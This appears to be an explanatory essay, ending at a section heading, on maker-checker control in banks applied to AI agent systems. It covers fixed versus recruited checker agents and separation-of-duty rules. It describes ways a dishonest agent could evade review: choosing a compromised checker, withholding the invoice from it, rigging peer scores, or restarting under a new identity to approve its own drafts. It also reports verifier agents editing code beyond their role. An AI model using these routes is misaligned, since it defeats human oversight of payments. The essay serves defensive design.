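# Should Oversight Roles in AI Agent Systems Be Fixed, Assigned at Run Time or Recruited?

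## What maker-checker control is, and which parts of it can vary

In maker-checker control, one party prepares an action and a different party has to approve it before it takes effect. When banks use it for payments, the employee who enters the payment is the maker and the employee who approves it is the checker. Bankers also call it dual control or the four-eyes principle, but they use the terms loosely. For example, the Basel Committee (2024), which sets the international standards for bank supervision, groups segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures under the four-eyes heading. All of these rest on separation of duty, the rule that no single party may carry out every step of a sensitive action.

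Developers of AI systems now copy this arrangement by having one program check the work of another. A bank decides well in advance which employees may approve payments, whereas some AI systems pick or create the checker during the work. The question is which parts of the check a designer has to fix beforehand and which may vary.

### One payment, from entry to release

A wire transfer at a US bank is a typical example of maker-checker control. According to FFIEC's *Funds Transfer Operations (Wire Room)*, part of the US banking regulators' shared examination handbook, a customer typically requests the transfer at the teller window or through a loan officer, though orders also arrive by phone, fax and online. The bank first confirms that the request is genuine, using code words, calls back to the customer, and corporate resolutions that name the employees who may order payments for a company.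 An operator in the wire room then types the order into a terminal linked to Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for moving money between banks. The bank should send the order only after an employee independent of the operator has verified, at a second terminal, that it is accurate and properly authorized.

The check comes before release because the money is hard to get back. FFIEC's *FedLine* (2003) explains that the receiving account has the funds as soon as the Federal Reserve has processed the message. The booklet covers the PC software that many banks used to send such orders at the time. The software is long out of date, but its settings show unusually clearly what a bank could adjust.

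A bank could set which fields of the order the checker had to retype. FFIEC recommended at least the dollar amount and suggested the account and routing numbers as well. If the bank set none, the checker only had to look at the order before releasing it. A person can look at a screen without reading it, but retyping an amount from the customer's request has some chance of exposing a mistake in the first entry.

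If the checker refuses, the order stays in the bank until somebody corrects or drops it. A corrected order needs verification like any other, so a refusal usually starts a second round of verification.

### Variants of the check, and its two purposes

In the wire room, the two people act in sequence, while other two-person controls require a joint decision. Some banks split a vault's combination between two employees so that neither can open it alone, and the two officers of a Minuteman missile crew must each agree that a launch order is valid and then turn their keys at the same moment. A checker instead receives finished work, shaped by what the maker chose to include or leave out. Findings about pairs who decide together therefore apply to maker-checker control only with some care.

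Review after the fact is another separate control. The Basel Committee's *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026) assigns internal auditors to evaluate a bank's controls and bars them from designing or operating those controls, so an auditor cannot also approve payments. Many institutions use both approval beforehand and review afterwards. NCUA's *Wire Transfer Internal Controls* (2017), guidance for examiners of US credit unions, lists three roles for larger institutions: an initiator, an approver, and a reconciler, who compares the records after the money has moved. The reconciler can discover a theft and may deter another, but cannot stop a transfer that has already been made.

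The wire-room check also has two purposes, catching mistakes and stopping fraud, and a checker may be good at one and useless at the other. A careful friend of the operator will notice a misplaced decimal point but may still approve a payment to the operator's cousin. A careless stranger will miss the decimal point but still makes theft harder, because the operator must now find an accomplice or hope the stranger misses the fraudulent payment.

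### Agents, orchestrators and reviewer agents

An AI agent is a program that takes a goal, works out the steps towards it and carries them out with little human input, usually by operating other software. Most current agents run on a large language model, a system that has learned from large amounts of text to generate its output piece by piece. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, gives the example of a warehouse agent that detects a delivery, retrieves the bill and initiates the payment. It describes adoption in payments as early, with technology firms, payment networks and banks still experimenting. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, already put out 12 proposed practices for AI in finance for consultation in June 2026, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls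 on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

Larger jobs often involve several agents. An orchestrator, which can be an agent or a program, divides the task and hands the parts to other agents, called subagents. A reviewer agent judges what another agent has produced. It is a checker in the banking sense only if the action cannot go ahead without its approval, and many reviewer agents lack that power. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a design in which an orchestrator sends a proposed code change to separate subagents for security, test coverage and style, then combines their findings into a single review. An objection from the security subagent reaches the outside world only through the orchestrator, and Anthropic warns that details often get lost after several such handoffs.

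The design that Anthropic calls generator-verifier is a closer match to the wire room. The generator produces a draft, and the verifier either accepts it or rejects it with feedback. The generator then revises the draft until the verifier accepts it or the system reaches a maximum number of rounds. A system that reaches the limit either passes the case to a human or returns the best attempt with caveats. Returning the best attempt is reasonable for a reply to a customer, but for a payment it would mean sending money that the checker had refused to release.

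Designers of AI agent systems also choose what the reviewer sees. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces a service in which a grader compares an agent's output with written criteria. The grader has its own context window (the text a model can see at one time) so that the first agent's reasoning does not influence the verdict. Anthropic reports up to 10 points more task success than with a standard prompting loop. That figure reflects the combined effect of the written criteria, the separate grader and the extra attempts, so it does not show how much the separation contributed. It also concerns mistakes rather than fraud.

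Davidovic and Tourpe argue that fixed rules, rather than a reviewer agent, should authorize payments. A language model can give different outputs for the same input, so they would use it only upstream, where the system forms and plans a payment. Fixed rules, such as a spending limit or a list of approved payees, give the same result every time. These rules can't establish whether the goods on an invoice ever arrived, even when the invoice is within the limit and from an approved payee. A person or an agent still has to examine the case to judge that.

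### A running example

Suppose a company's payments agent, the maker, drafts transfers to suppliers, and some have the wrong amount or go to an account that does not belong to the supplier. Each transfer needs approval from one checker agent. A checker mistakenly approves 10% of the bad transfers, and this share is its miss rate. The company has a pool of 12 possible checkers. Three of them would approve whatever the maker wanted approved, and the company does not know which three. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

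The design of the check should include how refusals are handled, because repeated attempts raise the chance that a bad transfer gets through. Suppose an honest checker misses 10% of bad transfers, and the payments agent can resubmit a refused transfer unchanged and have it judged afresh each time. The chance that a bad transfer gets through within *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 10% for one attempt, 27% for three and just over half for seven. A real checker would probably repeat some of its verdicts, so the chance would rise more slowly, but without a cap on attempts the 10% figure still understates the system's miss rate.

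### Four choices

The checker position, the step at which the process requires approval, is distinct from its occupant, the person or agent that approves a given action. A designer has four choices to make: whether an action can skip the position, who may occupy it, who selects the occupant, and how long the occupant stays. Fixing one of these does not fix the others.

Banks let some payments skip the check. FedLine had a dollar threshold below which no second operator was necessary. FFIEC recommended setting it at $0.00, so that every transfer needed verification, and wanted the board of directors to approve any higher figure and record the decision in its minutes. A threshold of $99,999,999,999.99 switched the check off. Staff with supervisor access could also override it, so the regulators wanted such access active only in unusual situations. The Federal Reserve Banks (2019) describe a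 similar setting in later software, which holds either all outgoing messages for a supervisor's review or only those above a chosen value. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reported in October a similar idea for AI agents, a call for firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for human approval. Any such trigger has a drawback. If the company in the example exempts transfers under $1,000, the miss rate for those transfers is 100%, and a dishonest maker has a reason to split large payments into small ones.

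The second choice, eligibility, had three settings in FedLine. The loosest let the operator who entered an order also verify it. The middle setting excluded only the operator who had last changed the order, so if Ana entered a transfer and Ben corrected it, Ana could verify it. The strictest excluded anyone who had entered or changed the order. FFIEC recommended the strictest and accepted the middle one. The Federal Reserve Banks' *Fedwire® Offline Services as a Limited Contingency Tool* bars the same individual from both originating and verifying a transfer when a bank's systems are down and it phones in its orders. FDIC's *Wire Transfers* (2025), a module for US bank examiners, still directs them to look at who can initiate transfers and who can approve them.

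Small institutions cannot always meet such a rule. NCUA allows a credit union with few employees to rely on a board member for approval. FFIEC suggests rotating duties and reviewing payment orders internally where full separation is difficult. An AI system is rarely short of staff in this way, because it can start another copy of a model in moments. It is much less clear whether a copy counts as a different party, and formal separation rules have to settle that question.

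The selector is the person or system that decides which eligible party checks which action. Every bank on FedLine had to appoint a local security administrator, who gave some employees access to enter orders and others access to verify them. FFIEC advised banks to generally have no more than two administrators and to keep them out of daily payment work, because they could bypass the controls. The administrator thus decided which employees were eligible, but the verification setting did not specify which of them checked a particular order.

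In agent systems, the orchestrator often selects the checker, and it can do so while the system is running. Choosing an existing agent at that stage is run-time assignment, while finding or creating an agent for the position is recruitment. Either can let the maker choose its own checker, as happens when the orchestrator produces a draft and then dispatches a subagent to verify it. Anthropic treats this arrangement as one form of generator-verifier. In the running example, a random draw from the pool would pick one of the three compromised agents a quarter of the time, but a payments agent that knew which three they were and could choose its checker would pick one of them every time.

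The last choice is how long an occupant stays in the role, and advice from banking and software differs. The Basel Committee warns that auditors who repeatedly perform the same routine tasks may lose some of their capacity for critical judgement, and it recommends rotating them periodically where this would not lose too much expertise. Anthropic points out that agents kept on across many assignments build up knowledge of their area and do better work as a result, whereas subagents that terminate after one task each start from nothing. However, Anthropic is discussing agents that do the work rather than people who examine it, as auditors do.

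### Three senses of independence

Nearly every rule about checkers requires independence, which can mean three things. Independence of errors means the checker fails on different cases from the maker. Independence of interest means the checker gains nothing from approving. Independence of authority means the maker did not choose the checker, cannot instruct it and cannot remove it.

Banking standards deal mostly with the checker's interests and authority. The Basel Committee wants control staff to be paid independently of the business lines they oversee, and to have enough expertise and standing to check the people who bring in business effectively. Expertise helps against mistakes, but neither requirement ensures that the checker's blind spots differ from the maker's. Having the checker retype an amount, or grade work without seeing the reasoning behind it, comes closer to ensuring this.

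A checker can have one kind of independence and lack another. Suppose the company's treasurer installs a second copy of the payments agent's model as the checker, with no stake in the outcome. The copy is independent in interest and authority, but it may well misread the same invoices. An experienced accountant on the maker's team would misread different ones but shares the team's bonus. A skilled outside reviewer on a flat fee still lacks independent authority if the maker can replace them after an unwelcome refusal. For catching honest mistakes, the checker mainly needs to make different errors from the maker, while independence in interest and authority matters more for catching fraud.

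The case for a fixed checker is that everybody knows beforehand who will approve what. The company can test that one agent thoroughly, measure its miss rate and hold its operator to account, and the maker cannot steer a bad transfer to a lenient reviewer.

The case for a variable checker starts with the three compromised agents in the pool. If the company happens to make one of them the permanent checker, every bad transfer the maker wants approved goes out. Even an honest fixed checker gives a dishonest maker plenty of time to learn its weak spots. Choosing a checker for each transfer makes it harder for the maker to prepare, and lets the system match a difficult transfer with an agent that understands it.

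## Assigning and recruiting checkers while an AI system runs

A system that chooses checkers while it runs may find a better reviewer for each case than a designer could have named in advance. Experiments with teams of language-model agents give this idea some support, but most measure how well a team does a task, and few measure how often a reviewer lets a bad action through.

### Three ways to fill a role

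A designer can fix every agent's role before the work starts (static role allocation) or let the system decide the roles as it runs (dynamic role allocation). *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, classes ChatDev as static because its agents have set places in a software pipeline that runs from planning through coding to testing. Static roles keep responsibilities clear and coordination overhead low, but the team may cope badly with a task the designer did not foresee.

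The simplest dynamic method is selection from a pool. An agent or program reads the task, works out which skills it needs and picks a suitable agent from those available. In the running example, if a transfer pays an invoice written in Korean, the orchestrator might send it to the one checker out of 12 that reads Korean well. Qi and colleagues point out that this flexibility requires extra coordination, because the agents must track the task, the available resources and one another's roles.

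With self-selection, each agent looks at the task, and sometimes at what the others have done, and decides for itself which role to take or whether to sit out. That is harmless when agents are writing a report together, but it can leave a checker position empty. The company would need a rule that a transfer is held until an agent has claimed and approved it.

A system can also create the agent it needs. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the orchestrator does none of the work itself and has only two tools, one for delegating a subtask and one for finishing. When it delegates, it specifies the new agent's instructions, context, tools and underlying model. The new agent typically returns a short summary, any files and error messages. An agent that creates a checker this way controls almost everything that could make the checker independent. If a dishonest payments agent gave its new checker the draft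 transfer but not the supplier's invoice, even a careful checker could not tell that the amount was wrong.

### Matching the agent to the case

*Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a way of selecting agents for debates, in which several models argue over a question before settling on an answer. In one of its two debate formats, one agent defends an answer, another attacks it, much as a checker would, and a third decides.

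Before each debate, every candidate model writes a sample contribution for every role. All the candidates then score all the samples, including their own, against criteria for the role, and the model with the highest average score gets the role. In one maths problem, one candidate for the attacking role agreed with the defender's wrong answer and scored 2, while another disputed it and scored 5. A selector using only each model's general ability could not have predicted which one would object to this mistake.

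The candidates were Claude 3.5, Nova Premier and Pixtral Large. On GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, the peer-scored teams got 59.2% right in the attack-and-defend format, against 54.2% for the best uniform team, which used the same model in every role, and 55.6% for the best of three randomly assigned teams. In the other format, where each role uses a different method of reasoning, the peer-scored teams got 66.3%, against 58.9% for the best uniform team and 60.3% for the best random one. Zhang and colleagues also report gains of up to 74.8% over uniform assignment and 29.7% over random assignment, but these are relative gains from the most favourable comparisons.

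Even the smaller gains don't show that choosing a team for each question beats a good fixed team. The random teams kept the same models in the same roles for the whole benchmark, so they were fixed teams that nobody had tried to optimize. Three models can fill three roles in 27 ways, and the comparison covers six of them. *RouteAudit* (2026) sets a stricter standard for choosing among verifiers by testing whether any adaptive choice improves on the best single fixed subset, which may contain no verifiers.

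*Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to meeting that standard. The team, working at the bank Wells Fargo, used ten language models as judges to score summaries and answers drawn from documents. For each judge, they trained a small predictor on texts that people had already scored. The predictor uses features such as length, complexity and topic to estimate whether that judge will agree with a human expert on a new text. The system then picks the judges with the highest estimates and gives more weight to the more reliable ones.

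One of their tests was whether the source text supported an answer. The juries chosen for each text had a correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.68 with the human ranking, compared with 0.65 for a fixed jury with weights fitted to human scores, 0.63 for the best single judge and 0.58 for an average of all ten judges. Kendall's tau measures how often two rankings put pairs of items in the same order. Leaving ties aside, 0.68 means that the jury and the humans agree on 84% of pairs, and 0.65 means 82.5%. Choosing judges for each text was much better than a plain average but only slightly better than a well-tuned fixed jury.

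The gain comes from differences between judges. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged short answers about as well as the others but gave too many top marks to long ones, so the system learned to avoid it there. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) likewise found that some leading models were strict and others permissive, even when their overall scores were similar. In *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), models from three companies verified other agents' work, mostly on software tasks. Of the failing submissions on which they gave a verdict, GPT-5.4 Mini approved 36%, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 60% and Gemini-3 Flash approved 77%.

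So it matters a great deal who does the checking, and a good selector can help. But the selector in the Wells Fargo study had two advantages. It had learned from texts with known human scores, and the agent that wrote the text had no say in the choice. A payments company would need past transfers with reliable verdicts to train a similar selector, and Li and colleagues found that their predictors carried over only partly to new subject areas. Selection also did little for long, complex answers, because even the top-ranked judges struggled with them.

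Peer scoring needs no such training data, but it is an inefficient way to pick a checker. With 12 candidates for one position, the system would collect 12 sample verdicts and 144 scores before the real check began. If 12 agents have already examined the transfer, the company might as well count their verdicts instead of choosing one agent to check it again.

It also relies on honest peers. Suppose twelve agents, three of them compromised, score every candidate from 1 to 5, including themselves. The nine honest agents give the best honest candidate an average of 4 and one compromised candidate an average of 3.5. If the three compromised agents give each other and themselves 5 and everyone else 1, the compromised candidate wins with an overall average of about 3.9 to 3.3.

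### Agents that choose their own roles

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared ways of coordinating agents over more than 25,000 task runs, using eight models and teams of 4 to 256 agents. Under the Coordinator protocol, one agent analyses the task and gives every other agent a role. Under Sequential, the agents act in a fixed order. Each reads the finished work of those before it, then chooses a role or sits out. Under Broadcast, all the agents announce the roles they intend to take, then make a final choice. Under Shared, they all choose at once, guided only by a record of roles from earlier tasks.

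Another language model graded the solutions for accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness, on a combined scale from 0.25 to 1. In a pilot with eight agents, Sequential scored 0.724, Coordinator 0.640, Broadcast 0.510 and Shared 0.503. In a later test with 16 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sequential scored 0.875 and Coordinator 0.767. Two other models showed gains of about 12% from Sequential. Dochkina explains the results by saying that agents can see from finished work what is still missing, whereas announced intentions may change and old records may not fit the new task.

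The Coordinator also assigns roles at run time, so this result compares an agent that assigns roles to the others with agents that choose their own, and it isn't evidence against fixed roles. When Dochkina compared free roles with fixed ones directly, the differences were smaller and mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed ones. GLM-5, a weaker model in these tests, scored 0.519 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed ones.

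Dochkina concludes that self-organization helps only models above some threshold of capability. One sign of that capability is knowing when not to take part. Claude agents declined to participate 8.6% of the time, while GLM-5 agents declined only 0.8% of the time. But GLM-5 did gain from Sequential, so a fixed order may help even a model that handles complete freedom badly.

Dochkina also argues that assigning roles in advance copies a human limitation, because a language model can switch freely from architect to analyst. That is a reasonable argument about who should do the work, but it has little bearing on who should approve it, because saving on retraining isn't why banks separate makers from checkers. Dochkina's own, still theoretical proposal for governing self-organizing agents leaves coordination details to the agents but requires people to approve changes to metrics, governance and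 audit.

### Problems that no agent owns

The experiments so far reward teams for good answers. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether teams also respect ethical limits. Across 12 consulting and software tasks, teams were better than single agents at meeting business goals but worse at following their ethical specifications. Agents with a narrow part of the job overlooked constraints on the whole job, and well-behaved agents failed to correct badly behaved ones.

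In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested why this happens and what might prevent it. Their basic team had one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager split the job into eight parts, one for each coder. It could read the shared files but not edit them, and the coders could not message each other. For comparison, a single agent did the whole job. Some of the single agents got two extra sentences stressing responsibility for safety, to test whether changing the team had more effect than just mentioning safety. The researchers used five Anthropic models, with about 30 runs for a typical combination of model and set-up.

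In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget allowed treatment for only 14. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program caught.

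In the other task, a news recommender picked 50 articles out of 90. Half of the 90 were misinformation, and these tended to attract more views. Here, the safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

The basic team scored lower on safety than the single agent with every model on both tasks. Mythos Preview, the most capable model, had the widest gap on the sepsis task, at about 59 points, and the narrowest on the recommender task, at 3 points. A company could not have predicted either result by testing the model alone.

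Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group do less about a problem because others could also deal with it. Psychologists have studied this in human bystanders since the 1960s. In an agent team, a coder may test its own module and never run the whole program, or it may see that the program misses sepsis cases and leave that to another agent.

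To measure this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program on real data, seen harmful results and tried to fix them. Across 1,054 sepsis runs, single agents scored 24 points higher than basic teams. Adjusting statistically for these three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points, so they accounted for 84% of it. Of the three, trying to fix the results was most strongly linked to a good score.

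This suggests a cause but does not prove it, because the researchers could not assign those behaviours at random. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its labels, although it had to quote evidence for each behaviour it recorded. On the recommender, the same behaviours accounted for just 16% of the gap, an effect that was not statistically significant. At least one agent noticed harmful results in only about 7% of basic-team runs there, compared with 27% on sepsis.

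Adding checkers can cause the same problem in the check itself. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) found that the first checker on a list influenced the group disproportionately, and that reversing the order recovered up to 24 percentage points of accuracy. A system that assigns several checkers therefore also has to decide which one goes first.

### Reviewers and an appointed safety lead

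Srinivasan and colleagues tried three forms of review: each coder had its own reviewer, the coders reviewed each other, or the manager reviewed everything. All three were maker-checker controls, because a coder could not finish its part until the reviewer approved it. None of them reliably brought the team back to the level of a single agent. Telling reviewers to test the effect on the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either, nor did a group chat.

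A safety lead worked better. The researchers told the manager to make one of the eight coders responsible for the safety of the finished program, with the power to change any file. The researchers fixed the role in advance, and the manager chose who filled it at run time. Separately, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work. The table shows the gain in safety score over the basic team, in percentage points. The single-agent columns show how large the original gap was.

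| Model | Sepsis: single agent | Sepsis: lead | Sepsis: lead and document | Recommender: single agent | Recommender: lead | Recommender: lead and document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 78.9 | 84.2 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 23.1 | 29.0 | 16.6 | 7.0 | 15.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | 37.6 | 36.1 | 12.0 | 7.0 | 4.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 15.9 | 19.1 | 13.8 | −0.2 | 11.7 |
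| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | −0.6 | 10.9 | 14.6 | −5.6 | 10.4 |

On the sepsis task, the lead alone closed the gap for three of the five models and about two-thirds of it for Opus 4.7. On the recommender task, the lead alone added only 1.5 points on average, while the lead and the document together added 8.5. Using both was the most reliable arrangement across the two tasks.

The lead and the document seem to work differently. Testing, noticing harm and attempting a fix accounted for 76% of the lead's benefit on sepsis but only 6% of the document's. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document simply made the coders more cautious.

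Caution has downsides in these tasks that the safety score does not measure. A sepsis program that treated every patient would score 100%, so the gains beyond the single agent's level don't show that the lead was better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. Similarly, a payments checker could achieve a low miss rate by refusing many good transfers.

### Repairing the work and judging it

The experiment shows the value of having a lead, but it gives little evidence about the benefit of choosing a particular agent. All eight candidates were cooperative copies of one model, so the manager's choice probably made little difference. If some candidates were compromised, as in the running example, the choice could determine whether the check works at all.

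The lead had sole responsibility and, unlike a checker, could also repair the program itself. Two other arrangements help show how much the power to repair mattered. In one, the researchers told every coder to take responsibility for the safety of the whole system and to fix any problem they saw, in any module. This did not close the gap on sepsis, so permission to repair was not enough when everybody had it. In the other, the manager approved each part with safety in mind but could not edit anything, and that did not close the gap either.

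Srinivasan and colleagues did not test a lead who, like a checker at a bank, could block the finished program but not change it. The manager in the review experiment comes closest, but it had also divided up the work, and it approved the eight parts separately. Its failure is a bad sign for checkers who can approve or block work but not repair it, though it isn't conclusive.

A reviewer who cannot make changes might achieve less, for practical reasons. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) compared a dedicated reviewer with open discussion among peers on 4,181 hard maths problems. When the dedicated reviewer warned of an error, it was right 86% of the time. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) reports a figure of 64% for peer discussion. Peer discussion still produced more correct answers, because the solver could acknowledge the dedicated reviewer's warning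 and keep its answer anyway. A payment checker's refusal is stronger than advice because it stops the transfer, but the maker still has to work out what to correct.

The checker also has to be good at the task. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) found that adding a verifier was worth the cost only when the verifier could have planned the task better than the planner. With GPT-5.4 as planner and GLM-5.1 as verifier, accuracy fell by 5.1%. This supports choosing checkers by ability and suggests that a company with one excellent model may struggle to find a useful checker for it.

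Letting the checker make repairs would solve some of these problems but weaken the separation between making and checking. A lead who rewrites a file becomes the maker of that change, and in the sepsis team nobody else had to approve it. If a payments checker could correct the account number and release the transfer, one compromised agent could steal the money. The design could send the corrected transfer to another checker, as the strictest FedLine setting did, but the first checker would then be acting as a second maker.

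A designer also can't rely on telling the checker not to edit. Kim and colleagues compared teams whose roles existed only in the instructions with teams whose roles the operating system enforced through separate permissions. Verifiers tried to edit the code 256 times with instructions alone and 72 times under enforcement. Both kinds of team passed about the same share of tasks, so a company that looked only at the results would not have noticed the difference.

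### Fixed and recruited checkers compared

In the consulting tasks in *Aligning AI Teams*, agents wrote proposals for ten scenarios, which ranged from managing a car plant's waste to getting around sanctions. Some teams were flat, and in others a partner delegated work through four managers. The overseer, an ethics lead, sat outside this chain of delegation and had explicit authority over the team. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the proposals for ethical compliance on a scale from 1 to 7.

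With Opus 4.1, teams that had the ethics lead scored higher than the single agent, and adding a safety document raised the score further. Opus 4.7 also showed some gap between teams and single agents, and the other models showed smaller gaps. This suggests that an overseer can be effective without being appointed by the manager. But the manager-appointed lead and the independent lead worked on different tasks, so these results don't show whether oversight is weaker when the manager chooses the overseer. All the models came from Anthropic, which Srinivasan and colleagues name as a limitation.

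No experiment from 2026 appears to compare fixed checkers with recruited ones on how many bad actions they approve. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) studies the manager's coordination policy. It fills the roles in both its flat and hierarchical teams by the same random draw from a pool of five models, so it doesn't compare ways of filling them. The Wells Fargo study compares fixed juries with juries chosen for each case, but it measures agreement with human scores, and no agent in it tried to get a bad text accepted.

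A direct test would give the same good and bad transfers to a fixed checker, a randomly drawn one, one picked by a trained selector and one picked by the maker. It would count the bad transfers each checker approved and the good ones it refused. In some runs, the maker would have to be trying to get the bad transfers approved. If the maker were always honest, letting it pick its own checker might look like the best of the four arrangements, since it has information about which parts of the work were difficult.

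## Rules that stop an agent from approving its own work

A system needs a rule that stops whoever makes a transfer from also approving it, however the system chooses its checkers. Computer scientists began expressing such rules as formulas in the 1980s. Some versions fix each party's role permanently, while others let parties switch roles between transactions.

### Both sides of the trade at Barings

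Barings, a British merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 because of losses at its futures business in Singapore. Nick Leeson, the general manager and head trader there, ran both the front office, which made the trades, and the back office, which settled and recorded them. The official inquiry reported its findings that July in the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). According to Finance Train's summary, *Barings Bank*, the inquiry found that the losses came from unauthorized trading that Leeson concealed, and that nobody noticed sooner because of a serious failure of controls and managerial confusion.

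The losses grew while they went undiscovered. According to The Independent's account of the inquiry, they were still moderate in 1993 and had passed £200 million by the end of 1994, when closing the positions would have been humiliating but survivable. Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank* gives a total of £827 million, which later rose to £927 million, so most of the loss came in 1995. An independent back office would have kept records that Leeson could not falsify, and London might have learned of the losses while the bank could still absorb them.

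A settlement office is more like the wire room's reconciler than its checker, because it handles trades after they are made. It also needs authority independent of the traders. A back-office clerk who reported to Leeson would have been a weak check on him, even though a second person was doing the job. Several managers told the inquiry that they were confused about who was responsible for Singapore, so separating trading from settlement might not have been enough to save the bank.

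### The static rule

In a 1987 paper on commercial security, David Clark and David Wilson named two main defences against fraud and error. One was to let staff change data only through approved procedures. The other was separation of duty. They wanted a different person to carry out each step of an operation, and proposed that a computer system let each user run only certain programs.

Later systems expressed this through role-based access control, in which permissions belong to roles and an administrator assigns users to the roles. Ferraiolo (2001), a proposal for a US standard, defines static separation of duty as a limit on those assignments. For a maker and a checker, it comes down to this:

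members(maker) ∩ members(checker) = ∅

In words, no user may hold both roles. The general version forbids any user to hold *n* or more roles from a given set. For example, a company could forbid anyone to hold three or more of the four roles in purchasing. In the running example, the payments agent would hold only the maker role, the 12 other agents would hold only the checker role, and no agent would ever switch roles.

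*Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) calls the static rule too rigid to be practical. The objection draws on *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (Nash and Poland, 1990), which describes how a purchasing department actually works. Clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorize payment, but an idle officer will help enter invoices when there is a backlog. Nash and Poland warn that if the rules forbid this kind of flexibility, staff will get around them, for example by borrowing each other's passwords.

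This objection is weaker for AI agents because a company with a backlog can start more agents that only draft, and agents don't take breaks. But a static rule works only if each agent keeps its identity. If the company can shut down a maker and restart the same program an hour later as a checker under a new name, the rule does very little to stop the program from approving its own work.

### The session rule

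Dynamic separation of duty, in Ferraiolo's definition, lets a user hold both roles but not use both in one session, the period for which the user is logged in. For every session *s*:

| active(*s*) ∩ {maker, checker} | < 2

In Ferraiolo's example, a shop employee may act as a cashier or as the supervisor who approves corrections to a cashier's open drawer. To become the supervisor, the employee first has to drop the cashier role, which forces the drawer to close.

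The protection here comes mostly from closing the drawer, and a draft transfer has no equivalent step. An agent could draft a transfer, end its session, start another as a checker and approve its own draft without breaking the rule, just as Leeson could have complied by trading in the morning and keeping the books in the afternoon.

### The history rule

Nash and Poland proposed looking at the item and not at the session. A user may carry out a step on an item if the user has permission for that kind of step and has carried out no other step on the same item. Let M(*t*) be the agents that entered or changed transfer *t*, and A(*t*) the agents that approved it. Then, for every transfer:

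M(*t*) ∩ A(*t*) = ∅

Suppose the company lets all 13 of its agents both draft and check transfers. When one agent drafts a transfer, any of the other 12 can approve it, and the drafter of one transfer can check the next. The agents in the two roles keep changing, but no transfer goes out without a second agent's approval. The table compares the three rules for two of these agents, A and B.

| Event | Static rule | Session rule | History rule |
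|---|---|---|---|
| A only ever drafts, B only ever checks, and B approves A's transfer | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| A drafts a transfer, starts a new session and approves a different transfer by B | Blocks | Permits | Permits |
| A drafts a transfer, starts a new session and approves that same transfer | Blocks | Permits | Blocks |
| A uses both roles in one session and approves a transfer by B | Blocks | Blocks | Permits |

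The session rule permits the one event that the company most needs to stop, and blocks a harmless one.

Simon and Zurko use the name history-based separation for a slightly looser rule, under which no user may perform *all* the steps of a task on the same item. If the only steps are drafting and approving, it gives the same result as the stricter rule. With three steps, it leaves the same gap as FedLine's middle setting, because someone who enters a transfer can still approve it after a colleague has corrected it. A designer who wants to stop makers from approving their own work should therefore use the stricter rule.

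### Keeping the history

The history rule depends on a reliable record of who did what. *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties* (Sandhu, 1988) proposed storing that record with the item itself. *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) gives the example of a cheque that a clerk prepares, a supervisor approves and a clerk issues. At first the cheque's record lists only these steps and roles. When Tom prepares the cheque, the software replaces "clerk" with "Tom" in the first line, and when Dick approves it, the software replaces "supervisor" with "Dick", so the list of permissions gradually becomes a history. If Tom then tries to issue the cheque, the software refuses because his name is already in the record, but another clerk, Harry, can issue it.

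Nash and Poland describe a similar label with a space for each kind of step. They add that when somebody changes the data, the software can clear the steps the change made invalid, so that someone has to do them again. Otherwise, a payments agent could get a $100 transfer approved and then change it to $100,000.

One of Sandhu's suggestions would be risky with agents. If a supervisor has prepared a cheque and no other supervisor is available to approve it, Sandhu would let a clerk take over responsibility for the preparation. The software would replace the supervisor's name with the clerk's, and the supervisor could then approve the cheque. A human clerk has some reason to check somebody else's work before taking responsibility for it, but a compliant agent might not check, and another agent could then use it to get around the rule and approve its own drafts. Nash and Poland's version is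 a little safer, because the second person has to run the step again.

Checking only the record of the transfer can also miss relevant history. Sandhu points out that a supervisor who created an account should not approve cheques charged to it. In the running example, agent A might add a thief's bank account to the list of approved suppliers. If agent B then innocently drafts a transfer to that account, A is allowed to approve it because A has never touched the transfer. The software also has to check the payee's history.

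### What counts as the same party

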